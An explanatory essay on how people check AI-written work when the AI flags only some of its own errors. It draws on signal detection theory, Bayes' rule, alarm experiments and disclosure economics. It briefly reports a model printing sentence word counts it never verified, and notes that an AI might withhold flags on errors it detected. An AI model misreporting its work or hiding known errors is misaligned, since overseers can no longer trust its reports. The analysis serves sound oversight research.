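# How people check an AI's work when the AI flags only some of its own errors

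## Flags, silence and the two ways of trusting an alarm

Partial self-flagging occurs when an AI system marks only some of the errors in its own output. Suppose an analyst asks a language model for a twelve-page report on a supplier. The model marks three passages as doubtful: an exchange rate, the date of a merger and the paraphrase of a contract clause. The analyst looks them up, finds all three wrong, corrects them and sends the report on. The analyst misses an error on page nine that the model did not mark, a revenue total that counts one subsidiary twice.

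The analyst may have read page nine as carefully as any other page and missed the error, or may have taken the missing flag as a sign that the page was sound and read it faster. The two cases look alike to an observer, but only in the second did the flags help cause the analyst to miss the error.

A flag is any signal that a particular item may be wrong, such as a warning light in a cockpit, a computer's prompt on an X-ray or a "low confidence" highlight in a text. The overseer is the person who checks the output and is responsible for the final decision.

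### Forms of self-flagging

AI systems can flag their own work in several ways. A writing tool can highlight words or figures that the model gave a low probability. A chatbot can state a doubt in its answer or attach a confidence score, such as 70%. A coding agent, which carries out a programming task over many steps on its own, can stop midway and ask the user which of two readings of the task is right. Some of these flags locate a possible error more precisely than others. A highlight marks a particular word, whereas a score for a whole answer leaves the overseer to find the weak part.

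A model can also write a separate report on its own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one such method, which the company tried on a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a further message prompts it to write a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have satisfied, gives a judgment on whether it satisfied each one, and lists uncertainties and close calls. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so reporting a shortcut carries no penalty. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It printed the required count after each sentence without making sure that the sentence had that length, then listed the instruction as not met in its confession.

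People now review a large amount of AI-written work. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of all pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. A pull request is a proposed change that has to pass review before it enters a project. The figure counts first drafts, not lines of code, and includes only agents that GitHub can detect. GitHub considers it a minimum.

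Not all of these changes get a careful human review. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said that their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, so its suggestion that reviewers are overstretched deserves some caution, but better data also suggest this. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used work records from 718 firms and took advantage of differences in when the firms adopted AI tools. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

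That would be surprising if reviewers had begun approving the agents' work with little scrutiny. But the figure is an average over all changes and does not separate passages that an agent had marked as doubtful from those it had not. Flags can help an overloaded reviewer decide where to look first, but they become a problem if the reviewer also uses them to decide what to skip.

### Four outcomes

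Each item in an AI's output, such as a sentence, figure or line of code, is either correct or wrong, and the AI either flags it or doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes. For example, suppose an AI produces 1,000 items and gets 100 of them wrong. It flags 120 items, of which 60 are actually wrong.

| | Wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 60 (correct flags) | 60 (false flags) | 120 |
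| **Not flagged** | 40 (missed errors) | 840 (correct silence) | 880 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that contain an error before any flagging, in this case 10%. Precision is the share of flags that mark a real error: 60 of 120, or 50%. Alarm researchers call it the positive predictive value, or PPV. Recall is the share of real errors that get a flag: 60 of 100, or 60%. Alarm researchers know it as the hit rate and doctors as sensitivity. The negative predictive value, or NPV, is the share of unflagged items that are in fact sound: 840 of 880, or about 95.5%. The error rate among unflagged items is the remainder, 40 of 880, or about 4.5%. (The numbers are for illustration; what models really catch varies with the model and the task.)

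The 40 missed errors are 4% of all items, 4.5% of the unflagged items and 40% of the errors, so the choice of denominator can easily mislead. An overseer who hears that 4% of items are unmarked errors will probably feel safer than one who hears that the system misses two errors in five, although both statements describe the same table. OpenAI's headline result for confessions is also easy to misread. It is a 4.4% "false negative" probability, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and OpenAI defines a false negative as the model not complying with its instructions and then not confessing. By that definition, the figure is a share of all answers, like the 4%, and recall cannot be calculated from it without knowing how often the model failed to comply.

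High precision doesn't make silence informative either. If the AI in the table had raised a single flag, on a real error, its precision would have been 100%, but the other 99 errors would have been among the 999 unflagged items. An unflagged item would then be wrong 9.9% of the time, almost exactly the base rate. Similarly, all three flags in the analyst's supplier report had proved right, which was good evidence about the model's flags but told the analyst very little about whether page nine was correct.

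### Compliance and reliance

Trust in an alarm may have two dimensions, though it is natural to speak of it as one attitude that can be stronger or weaker. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, found signs of this when students did a visual detection task modeled on the control of a production plant, helped by a two-state warning indicator. The validity of the warnings differed between groups, but students adjusted to this only in part and kept responding even to warnings that had no validity. Meyer proposed that *compliance* and *reliance* might need to be distinguished, and built a general analysis of warning systems on the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

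Compliance is acting on a flag when it appears. Reliance is holding back from action, or from checking, when no flag appears. Consider a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburetor, which can make the engine fail. A pilot who responds when the light comes on is complying. A pilot who takes no precautions against ice because the light is dark is relying. Likewise, an overseer complies by verifying a passage that the AI has marked and relies by giving the unmarked passages less attention. (Work on AI advice often uses "reliance" for any acceptance of an AI's answer. The alarm researchers' sense is narrower.)

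Compliance and reliance can occur separately. A cautious editor might verify every flag and still read the rest of the text line by line, which is full compliance with no reliance. Another editor, tired of false alarms, might stop opening the flags but still assume that unmarked text is fine. In the table, weak compliance could leave some of the 60 flagged errors uncorrected, and reliance could do the same for the 40 errors the AI didn't flag.

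They should also depend on different numbers. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that the response to an alert should depend only on the PPV, and the response to its absence only on the NPV. A reader needs to know that half the flags are justified when deciding whether to open one, but the decision to reread an unmarked paragraph requires the 4.5% and some idea of how serious an error would be.

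Real overseers may not separate their trust in an AI's flags from their trust in its silence, partly because they get different feedback on each. They learn that a flag was false as soon as they check it and find nothing wrong, but they may discover a missed error months later or never. They therefore see the AI's precision every day and its recall hardly at all, and could easily judge its silence by the quality of its flags.

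Alarm experiments can give an explicit all-clear that ordinary AI-written text lacks, which complicates comparing the two. Wiczorek and colleagues showed participants a red cue for a suspected threat and a green cue for "no threat". Confessions resemble this design, since they list the instructions the model rated as met. When an ordinary paragraph has no flags, the overseer has to infer the all-clear, and people may not trust that inference as much as they trust a green light.

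### The no-flag baseline

People miss errors even without a flagging system. The system's silence therefore explains the analyst's oversight on page nine only if the analyst would have caught the error without the system. The no-flag baseline is how people perform on the same items without such a system.

Suppose overseers check the 1,000 items with the flags showing and catch 12 of the 40 unflagged errors. If comparable overseers who see no flags also catch 12, the missing flags did no harm, and the errors were just hard to spot. If the overseers without flags catch 20, the flagging system caused the first group to miss 8 more errors. Only the second result is evidence of reading silence as clearance, which means checking an unflagged item less, or accepting it more readily, than if there were no flagging system.

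The baseline has to use the same items because unflagged errors are unlikely to be a random sample of errors. In OpenAI's tests, almost all of the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model did not detect. Human readers may well miss such errors too. Comparing how often overseers catch flagged and unflagged errors within a single output would therefore be a poor test, because they would probably catch a larger share of the flagged ones even if they inferred nothing from the absence of a flag.

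A drop below the baseline doesn't establish why people caught fewer errors. An overseer who spends most of an hour checking 120 flags has less time left for the 880 unmarked items, and could miss more errors among them even without believing they are safe. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to control the time available or ask people how many errors they expect among the unmarked items.

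Flags can also do this kind of harm and still be worth having. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and can flag 60 of them. Without flags, overseers catch half of each group, which is 30 of the 60 and 20 of the other 40. With flags, they catch 54 of the 60 but only 12 of the 40. The total caught rises from 50 to 66, even though overseers now miss 8 errors they would have found without flags. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious those 8 are.

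Wiczorek and colleagues built the baseline into their measure. Their participants looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, with cues in some blocks of trials and without cues in others. For each condition the researchers calculated a response threshold, *c*, from signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty:

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of real targets that a person reports, and *F* is the share of target-free images that the person wrongly reports. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. A higher *c* means that the person is less willing to report a target. The two kinds of trust are then differences from the baseline:

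compliance = *c*(baseline) − *c*(alert)

reliance = *c*(no alert) − *c*(baseline)

A score of zero means the cue did not change the person's threshold. Positive reliance means people became slower to suspect a problem when the system indicated none. Some relaxation is reasonable, because an error is less likely in that case.

In document review, for example, an overseer with no flags might query 70% of the wrong items and 30% of the sound ones, which gives a *c* of 0. On unflagged items in a flagged document, the same overseer might query 50% of the wrong items and 16% of the sound ones, so *c* rises to about 0.5, and reliance is 0.5. The overseer's ability to tell wrong items from sound ones, measured as *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), stays close to 1. The fall in the catch rate from 70% to 50% would not, on its own, show whether the overseer had become less willing to query items or was simply paying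 less attention.

### Two questions and the evidence on them

Few experiments have directly tested whether people checking AI output treat unflagged output as correct, or how precise the flags must be before they do. Much of the evidence therefore comes from older settings: laboratory alarms, false alarms in hospitals, air traffic control and weather warning, cancer screening with computer prompts, and warning labels on only some headlines or images. The evidence from AI itself includes measurements of how many of their own errors AI systems flag, and recent studies of people reading text in which a language model marks its doubts.

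## What the absence of a flag ought to tell a careful checker

In the table of 1,000 items, 10% of all items were wrong, compared with about 4.5% of the unflagged ones. A careful checker should therefore treat a missing flag as some evidence that an item is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on the base rate, the recall and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound items that the AI wrongly flags (60 of 900 in the table, or 6.7%).

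### Bayes' rule for an unflagged item

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the three numbers. Call the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false alarm rate *f*. An item can go unflagged because it is wrong and the AI missed it, which has probability *b*(1 − *r*), or because it is sound and the AI correctly left it alone, which has probability (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*). The chance that an unflagged item is wrong is the missed errors' share of that total:

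P(wrong | no flag) = *b*(1 − *r*) / [*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

In the table this is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.84), or about 4.5%.

The same calculation in odds shows how much evidence a missing flag provides. Before flagging, the odds that an item is wrong are 1 to 9. The AI leaves 93.3% of sound items and 40% of wrong ones unflagged, so a sound item is 2.33 times as likely to go unflagged. Multiplying the 9 by 2.33 gives odds of 1 to 21, which is the same 4.5% chance of error. If the AI placed its flags at random, the ratio would be 1 and a missing flag would provide no evidence.

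Precision does not appear in the formula and matters only through the false alarm rate, where its effect is usually small. Suppose the developer raises precision from 50% to 95% and keeps recall at 60%. False flags drop from 60 to about 3, so the unflagged pile grows from 880 items to 937. The pile still contains the same 40 errors, so its error rate falls only from about 4.5% to 4.3%, even though the flags would seem much better to the overseer.

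Raising recall reduces the error rate among unflagged items far more than raising precision does. With precision still at 50% and recall at 90%, only 10 of the 820 unflagged items, or 1.2%, are wrong. Precision has a larger effect only when it is very low. At 20%, the AI would need 300 flags to catch its 60 errors, and 5.7% of the remaining 700 items would be wrong. At 10%, the same as the base rate, neither a flag nor its absence carries any information.

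### Making one detector stricter

Recall often falls in practice, because a developer who wants more precise flags will often get them by making the AI flag less. Signal detection theory explains this tradeoff with a model in which the AI gives every item a suspicion score. The scores of sound items form a bell curve, and the scores of wrong items form another of the same width but with a higher average. The curves overlap, so an item with a middling score could be sound or wrong. O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, compare this to guessing a person's sex from height. Men are taller on average, but someone who is five feet six could be either.

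The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity, *d′*. The detector flags every item whose score exceeds a threshold. Moving the threshold changes how many items it flags but not how well it separates the two kinds of item. The table below is for a detector with a *d′* of 2 and a base rate of 10%, again with 1,000 items, and thresholds 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations above the average score for sound items.

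| Threshold | Errors flagged (of 100) | Sound items flagged (of 900) | Precision | Error rate among unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 143 | 37% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 71% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 16 | 1 | 93% | 8.6% |

With the threshold at 1, about 16% of sound items get a flag. Wrong items score 2 on average, one standard deviation above the threshold, so 84% of them get a flag. Most flags are false because sound items are nine times as common. A threshold of 2, the average for wrong items, catches half of them and flags only about 2% of sound items. At 3, almost no sound item gets a flag, but 84 of the 100 errors go unmarked. An unflagged item is then wrong 8.6% of the time, hardly better than the 10% the overseer would face with no flags.

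As the threshold rises, the flags go from mostly wrong to almost always right, but the error rate among unflagged items quadruples. Only a more sensitive detector improves both. With a *d′* of 3 and the threshold at 2, 80% of flags would be correct and 1.8% of unflagged items would be wrong.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. If only 1% of items were wrong, the detector in the middle row would have a precision of 18%, and 0.5% of unflagged items would be wrong. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have low precision, because the dangers they are built to detect are rare. When problems are common, precision is higher but the absence of a flag is less reliable. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, varied the base rate in an experimental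 alarm system so that its precision ranged from 10% to 90%. As precision rose, the negative predictive value fell from 98% to 41%, which means that at 90% precision there was a real problem in more than half of the cases where no alarm sounded.

An AI that makes fewer mistakes can seem to get worse at flagging them, even though its unflagged text has become more reliable. On a task where it makes many mistakes, its flags may look excellent even though the text it leaves unflagged may deserve little trust.

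### When a check is worth its cost

Knowing that 4.5% of unflagged items are wrong does not settle whether to check them. Manzey and colleagues describe rational responses to alarms and to their absence as choices by expected value, which weigh the probability of a problem against the costs and benefits of acting. Where people can verify the alarm system's output against other information, they must also consider the time that this takes. For an unflagged item, a simple version of the rule is to check when

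chance of an error × chance of finding it × cost of missing it > cost of the check

Suppose that rereading a passage against the overseer's own knowledge takes $5 worth of time and has a 50% chance of finding an error if there is one, and that an error would cost $200. If an unflagged passage has a 4.5% chance of containing an error, checking it saves 0.045 × 0.5 × $200 on average, or about $4.50, so the check isn't quite worth making. Without any flagging system, the chance of an error would be 10% and the expected saving $10, so the overseer should check. The overseer is therefore right to check unflagged passages less than they would check passages without a flagging system.

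The break-even point, the error cost above which a passage is worth checking, is more useful than either verdict. Without flags, it is $100. With the flags in the first table, it rises to $220 for unflagged passages, and raising precision to 95% at the same recall increases it only to about $234. Across the three thresholds in the second table, it falls from about $490 at the most lenient to about $117 at the strictest, so the system with the most impressive flags gives little reason to skip unflagged passages.

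Under the rule, an overseer checks either all items with the same numbers or none of them. But unflagged passages in a real document differ in how much an error would cost. In the supplier report, a double-counted revenue total might cost thousands of dollars, while a wrong floor number for the supplier's office would cost almost nothing. A missing flag lowers the estimated chance of an error in both but doesn't change what an error would cost, so the overseer should still check the revenue total.

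The rule also leaves out the information an overseer gains from checking. Overseers seldom know what share of its errors an AI flags on their own kind of work. If the 4.5% error rate for unflagged items is right, a thorough check of 100 of them, chosen at random, should find four or five errors. Finding 12 would be a strong sign that the absence of a flag is weaker evidence of correctness than the overseer thought. Checking such a sample can therefore be worthwhile even when checking any single item in it would not be.

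### The overseer as a second detector

The checking rule determines whether an overseer looks at an item. After looking, the overseer still has to decide how suspicious the item must seem before querying it, and the missing flag matters to that decision too. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed this situation in automated factories, airliner cockpits and power plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts a human operator, who may examine the data and confirm or reject the monitor's decision. They modeled the monitor and the operator as two detectors watching "partially correlated noisy channels", meaning that each receives imperfect information and some of the imperfections are common to both.

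Designers usually set the machine's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting does not give the best performance for the machine and operator together, which depends heavily on how the operator responds. They argued that designers could gain a lot by considering the operator's workload when choosing the threshold. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, illustrate the problem with a smoke alarm that responds to the faintest trace of smoke. It misses almost nothing, but the people in the building may learn to ignore it and end up less safe than with a less sensitive alarm. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, write that Sorkin and Woods's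 analysis implies that the pair may outperform the human alone only when false alarms are relatively few.

That argument for strict thresholds conflicts with the case for lenient ones in the second table. A strict threshold makes people more likely to act on a flag but leaves more errors unmarked. Gadala and colleagues doubt that one setting suits everyone. They had 47 people edit passages with a simulated spell-checker and told them that it could miss errors and mark correct words. The better threshold depended on both the editor's ability and the difficulty of the passage. For more able editors on easier passages, the more sensitive setting reduced errors by 30%. People were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting that worked better for them. The error count combined missed mistakes with wrong corrections, so it cannot isolate the effect of unmarked words.

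Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, build on the two-detector model to calculate how far a person's threshold should move after an alert and after silence. In their example, the person and the aid are equally sensitive, each with a *d′* of 1, and a false report is half as bad as a missed problem. A person working alone should set the threshold at −0.693, where zero is the midpoint between the two bell curves and a lower number means more readiness to report a problem. The best threshold drops to −1.321 after an alert and rises to 0.313 after silence. On the scale that Wiczorek and colleagues used, the best reliance here is therefore about 1.0.

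In this example, half the cases contain problems. At the thresholds given, a person working alone would catch about 88% of the problems and wrongly report 58% of the sound cases. Using the aid perfectly, the same person would still catch about 88% of the problems overall but wrongly report only 45% of the sound cases. The person would catch only about 57% of the problems that the aid misses, but would make up the difference by catching more of those it flags.

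People can therefore use the system perfectly and still catch fewer of the unflagged errors than they would with no flagging system. To call this a mistake, an experimenter has to show that people relaxed more than the system's performance warranted. For the AI in the first table, the warranted change is that an overseer should want evidence 2.33 times as strong before querying an unflagged item as before querying the same item with no flagging system.

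Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person and an aid that each have a *d′* of 1 can reach at most about 1.3 together. If the aid's *d′* is only 0.5, the maximum is about 1.08. A person who gives this weaker aid too much weight can do worse than they would alone. Giving it too little weight does no comparable harm, because performance only falls back to the person's unaided level.

Meyer and Kuchar conclude from earlier studies that people tend to give valid aids too little weight and invalid ones too much. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research in which people shifted their threshold in the direction of the aid's verdict, but by less than was optimal. These findings concern aids that judge something other than their own work, and Meyer and Kuchar's calculations assume that the aid's errors are unrelated to the person's. They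 acknowledge that in practice the aid and the person often share information, which reduces the benefit of combining their judgments.

### When the flagger also made the error

When an AI flags errors in its own work, one mistaken belief can cause both an error and the missing flag. Suppose a model has learned the wrong date for a merger and writes it in a supplier report. When the model reviews the passage, the date agrees with everything it has learned about the merger, so it raises no flag. If the model had been unsure and guessed, its review would have been more likely to detect the doubt. Self-flagging should therefore work best on guesses and worst on confident mistakes. Measurements of how often confident mistakes survive a model's own review help show how serious this problem is.

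Bayes' rule still holds here, as long as the recall in the formula is the model's recall on its own errors. A test that inserts errors written by someone else could make recall look too high, because the model has no mistaken belief that would keep it from noticing them. The 4.5% would then be too optimistic for the model's own writing.

Engineers face a related problem when they have independent teams write different versions of the same software as backups, so that one version works when another fails. The University of York's *Mitigating potential deviations* reports that the gains may be significant but are usually much smaller than they would be if the versions failed independently. One explanation is that separate developers make similar mistakes because some parts of the problem are inherently hard. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear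 evidence that diverse versions improve reliability but no agreement on how much. A model reviewing its own output has even less diversity, since the same system writes and checks.

The overseer can share the model's difficulties too. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out how this matters for a radiologist who looks for cancer with a computer that marks suspicious areas on X-rays. If the computer and the radiologist detect features separately, the chance that both miss one is

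P(both miss) = P(computer misses) × P(human misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two tend to fail on the same cases, negative if each tends to do well where the other fails, and zero if their failures are unrelated.

Applying the formula to the 100 errors in the first table shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 50 of them are easy to see and 50 are hard. The AI flags 45 of the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones, which again gives a recall of 60%. An overseer without flags would find 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones, or half overall. If the AI's misses and the overseer's were unrelated, the overseer would find half of the 40 unflagged errors and miss 20. But 35 of those 40 are hard, so the overseer finds only 11 and misses 29. The nine extra misses come entirely from the covariance, because the overseer checks just as carefully as without flags.

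Shared difficulty leaves the chance that an unflagged item is wrong at 4.5%, but it lowers the chance that rereading finds the error from 50% to 27.5%. At $5 a check, the break-even cost of an error rises from $220 to $400, so rereading becomes less worthwhile. A different kind of check is a better response. Suppose that looking up the original contract or accounts takes $15 worth of time and finds 90% of errors. This check breaks even at about $370, even though it costs three times as much, and it saves far more than rereading when errors are serious.

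Average recall can also be a poor guide to improvement. Strigini and colleagues gave an illustrative example in which 90% of cancers were easy to detect and 10% were difficult, and the radiologist and computer together missed 18.9% of them all. Cutting the computer's failures on easy cases to a tenth lowered the combined miss rate only to 18.7%, because radiologists usually found those cancers anyway. The same cut on difficult cases lowered it to 17.1%. A developer who improves self-flagging mainly on errors that readers would notice for themselves may report much better recall but help readers very little.

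How far an overseer shares an AI's blind spots remains an empirical question. An accountant may recognize a double-counted subsidiary at a glance, however confident the model was, and in that case the covariance between the model's misses and the overseer's could even be negative. The greater danger may be to experts on hard items. Gadala and colleagues suggest that an able person who is unsure may let the absence of a flag decide the matter, whereas a less able person would have missed the problem anyway. The shared-cause argument is therefore a reason to expect unflagged errors to be harder than average, but not to assume that no human can find them.

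### Senders who choose what to reveal

In the cases so far, the AI left errors unmarked because it failed to detect them. An AI might also detect a problem and not flag it because its training did not reward reporting it. Economists have studied a similar choice by sellers who know the quality of their goods and decide whether to disclose it. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why buyers should be suspicious when such a seller stays silent.

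Suppose product quality runs from 1 to 5, each level is equally common, and sellers may keep quiet but cannot lie. If nobody disclosed, buyers would expect a quality of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would gain by disclosing. Buyers would realize that the silent sellers had only a 1, 2 or 3, and would expect a 2. Sellers with a 3 would then disclose, the expected quality of the rest would drop to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 would disclose too. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to disclose, so buyers should infer from silence that the quality is 1. Economists call this unraveling. It requires disclosure to be free and verifiable, and buyers to know that the seller has the information.

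People need help to reason this far. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a simple game in which senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to their beliefs about what receivers would do, which were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

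The analogy with an AI's flags is imperfect because a flag discloses bad news. Full unraveling would also be the wrong standard for an AI that often doesn't detect its own errors. Its unflagged items include sound ones, errors it did not detect and perhaps some problems it detected but did not report. In the first table, an unflagged item is still more reassuring than an item from an AI with no flagging system. Incentives can change the mix of unflagged items. If training penalizes an AI for admitting faults, it may flag fewer of its errors than it can detect, which is why OpenAI kept the reward for confessions separate from the reward for answers.

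The experiment also doesn't show which mistake an overseer would make. Receivers may have trusted the senders too much, and an overseer with the same habit would trust unmarked text too much. Or receivers may have drawn no conclusion from silence. An overseer who did the same would treat unmarked text as if no flagging system existed, and would check it more than necessary. Misinformation researchers face the same ambiguity when they model how warning labels on some headlines affect belief in the rest. The finding on feedback applies more directly to overseers, because people who check AI-written text seldom learn soon afterwards which unmarked passages were wrong.

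## Laboratory experiments with alarms that are sometimes wrong

An ideal checker would base the response to an alarm on the alarm's precision, and the response to silence on its negative predictive value. Psychologists have compared people with this standard in laboratories, where they can control how often an alarm is wrong. Most of their experiments examine how people respond when an alarm sounds. Fewer measure how people respond when it stays silent, which matters more for errors the AI doesn't flag.

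### The cry-wolf effect

After many false alarms, people respond to the next alarm more slowly or ignore it. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, a name that Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, traces to a 1984 book by Shlomo Breznitz. The effect may appear only when precision, the share of warnings that are true, is quite low. Getty and colleagues timed people's responses to warnings of varying precision. According to Manzey and colleagues, people mostly responded at once when 39% or more of the warnings were true, and became clearly slower only at 25%, the lowest level tested.

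People can also respond to some alarms and not others. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) used alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% responded to all alarms or to none.

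When most alarms are true, matching (responding to alarms only as often as they are true) leads to more wrong decisions than responding to every alarm. Suppose that 75% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes the true ones from the false ones. A person who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while a person who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If half of an AI's flags marked real errors, an overseer who matched would check about half of the flags and leave about half of the flagged errors in the text.

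Meyer found that people had particular difficulty ignoring invalid warnings when the display integrated them with the information people were judging. A highlight on a doubtful word is similarly part of the text a person is checking, although the experiment did not involve reading text.

An overseer can usually check a flag before acting on it, but the simplest alarm experiments do not allow this. Being able to check seems to change how people respond. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2003 review by Bliss of his own studies, in which at most 12% of participants responded to every alarm or to none when they could verify alarms, compared with up to 52% when they could not.

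### A simulated chemical plant

Manzey and colleagues studied both situations in four experiments with 256 students. Each participant played the operator of a chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a control station, where an alarm system showed a red alarm for a suspected fault or a green light for an approved product. The participant had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals. A correct decision earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and each correct order earned 1.5.

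Participants learned how accurate the alarm system was by practicing on 100 containers with feedback and then seeing the true numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct green lights. In every condition, the system caught 80% of the faulty containers and raised a false alarm on 40% of the sound ones. Precision and negative predictive value differed between conditions only because the share of faulty containers differed.

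| Faulty containers | Precision of red alarms | NPV of green lights |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 98% |
| 18% | 30% | 93% |
| 33% | 50% | 86% |
| 54% | 70% | 72% |
| 81% | 90% | 41% |

In one experiment, 56 participants had no way to verify the system's output. By the second half of the session, they responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% of alarms were correct, and to nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were correct. Of the 35 people whose alarms were correct at most half the time, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some of them, and 3 responded to nearly all. Averaged together, these very different strategies looked like probability matching, in which each person responds to alarms about as often as the alarms are correct.

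Ignoring the alarms was often the best choice. When most alarms are false, a person can't tell which ones are real, and both kinds of mistake lose the same number of points, ignoring every alarm loses the fewest points. It also left more time for ordering chemicals, and participants with less precise alarms did place more orders. The cry-wolf effect can therefore be a reasonable response to a poor alarm, although it would be dangerous in a real plant, where a missed fault may do far more harm than a needless intervention.

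Participants' responses to the green lights varied less. In the three conditions where at least 86% of green lights were correct, every participant let almost all the approved containers pass. In the condition with 90% precision, 59% of the containers with a green light were faulty, so participants would have earned the most by sending all of those containers for rework. Only two of the ten participants sent more than nine in ten of them. The other eight kept trusting at least some green lights, even though they knew that most were wrong. They may have overrated the green lights because their alarms were so precise, but they may also have been reluctant to act against an explicit approval.

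### Checking, effort and workload

The researchers then let 80 other participants open the raw data on a container, which always revealed whether it was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which the participant could not order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared, with people checking most alarms and ignoring very few even when 90% were false. As a result, they made correct decisions on 98% of those alarms. When only 30% of alarms were false, people more often complied without checking and made correct decisions on only 82%.

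Checking also reduced participants' trust in green lights. They checked almost none of the green lights when 98% were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct. Only 10% of alarms were correct in the first condition, compared with 30% in the second, so participants checked green lights more often when the alarms were better. They seemed to respond mainly to how reliable the green lights were.

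Under the experiment's scoring, this was far too much checking. A check took eight seconds and gained about 0.28 points on average, because 7% of green lights were wrong and catching a wrong one turned a loss of two points into a gain of two. In the same time, a participant could have earned a little over one point from orders by working at the pace of those who could not check. The researchers suggest that people are more willing to risk a false alarm than a miss, even when both carry the same penalty. Participants accepted a 10% risk of error when they complied with very precise alarms, but seldom accepted the same risk when they ignored very imprecise ones.

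People were less cautious about green lights when checking took more effort. In an experiment with 60 participants, the researchers lengthened a check from about 8 to about 14 seconds. People checked somewhat less overall, especially after green lights. Another 60 participants had the original, shorter check but also had to open and close valves in sequence to replace coolant. Under this workload, people checked only about 9% of green lights when 93% were correct, compared with about 40% in the experiment without the valve task. They also ignored most alarms when only 10% of alarms were correct, so part of the cry-wolf effect returned.

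An overseer's workload may therefore matter as much as the quality of the flags. Looking up a source for an unmarked claim usually takes longer than 14 seconds, and most people who review AI-written work have other work to do. The experiments may also overstate how worthwhile checking is in document review, because the raw data always settled the question, whereas rereading a paragraph often doesn't.

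Manzey and colleagues found no obvious sign that false alarms weakened trust in green lights. Participants with the least precise alarms relied on green lights the most. But those participants also had the most reliable green lights, so their behavior does not show whether precision matters. If precise alarms make green lights seem safer, the much larger change in how reliable the green lights really were could easily have hidden that effect. The researchers acknowledge that they did not design the experiments to separate the effects of alarm precision and green-light reliability.

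### Holding the reliability of silence constant

Wiczorek and colleagues did separate them in an experiment with blurred grids of digits. Sixty students each judged 280 images, half of which contained the digit 3. Each image had 39% of its pixels inverted and disappeared after two seconds. The students gained ten points for each correct answer, lost ten for each wrong one, and learned after every image whether they had been right.

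Each session had 40 images without cues, then 100 with cues, then another 40 without and another 100 with. Each cue was a red or green rectangle that appeared two seconds before the image. In two groups of 15, green cues were correct 90% of the time. Red cues were correct 75% of the time in one of these groups and 95% in the other. The researchers calculated reliance by comparison with the preceding images without cues.

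Participants in the 95% precision group clearly relied on the green cue, but reliance in the 75% group was not distinguishable from zero. If precision had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one experiment in a hundred. Participants also reacted quickly, since their reliance did not change significantly between the earlier and later cued images.

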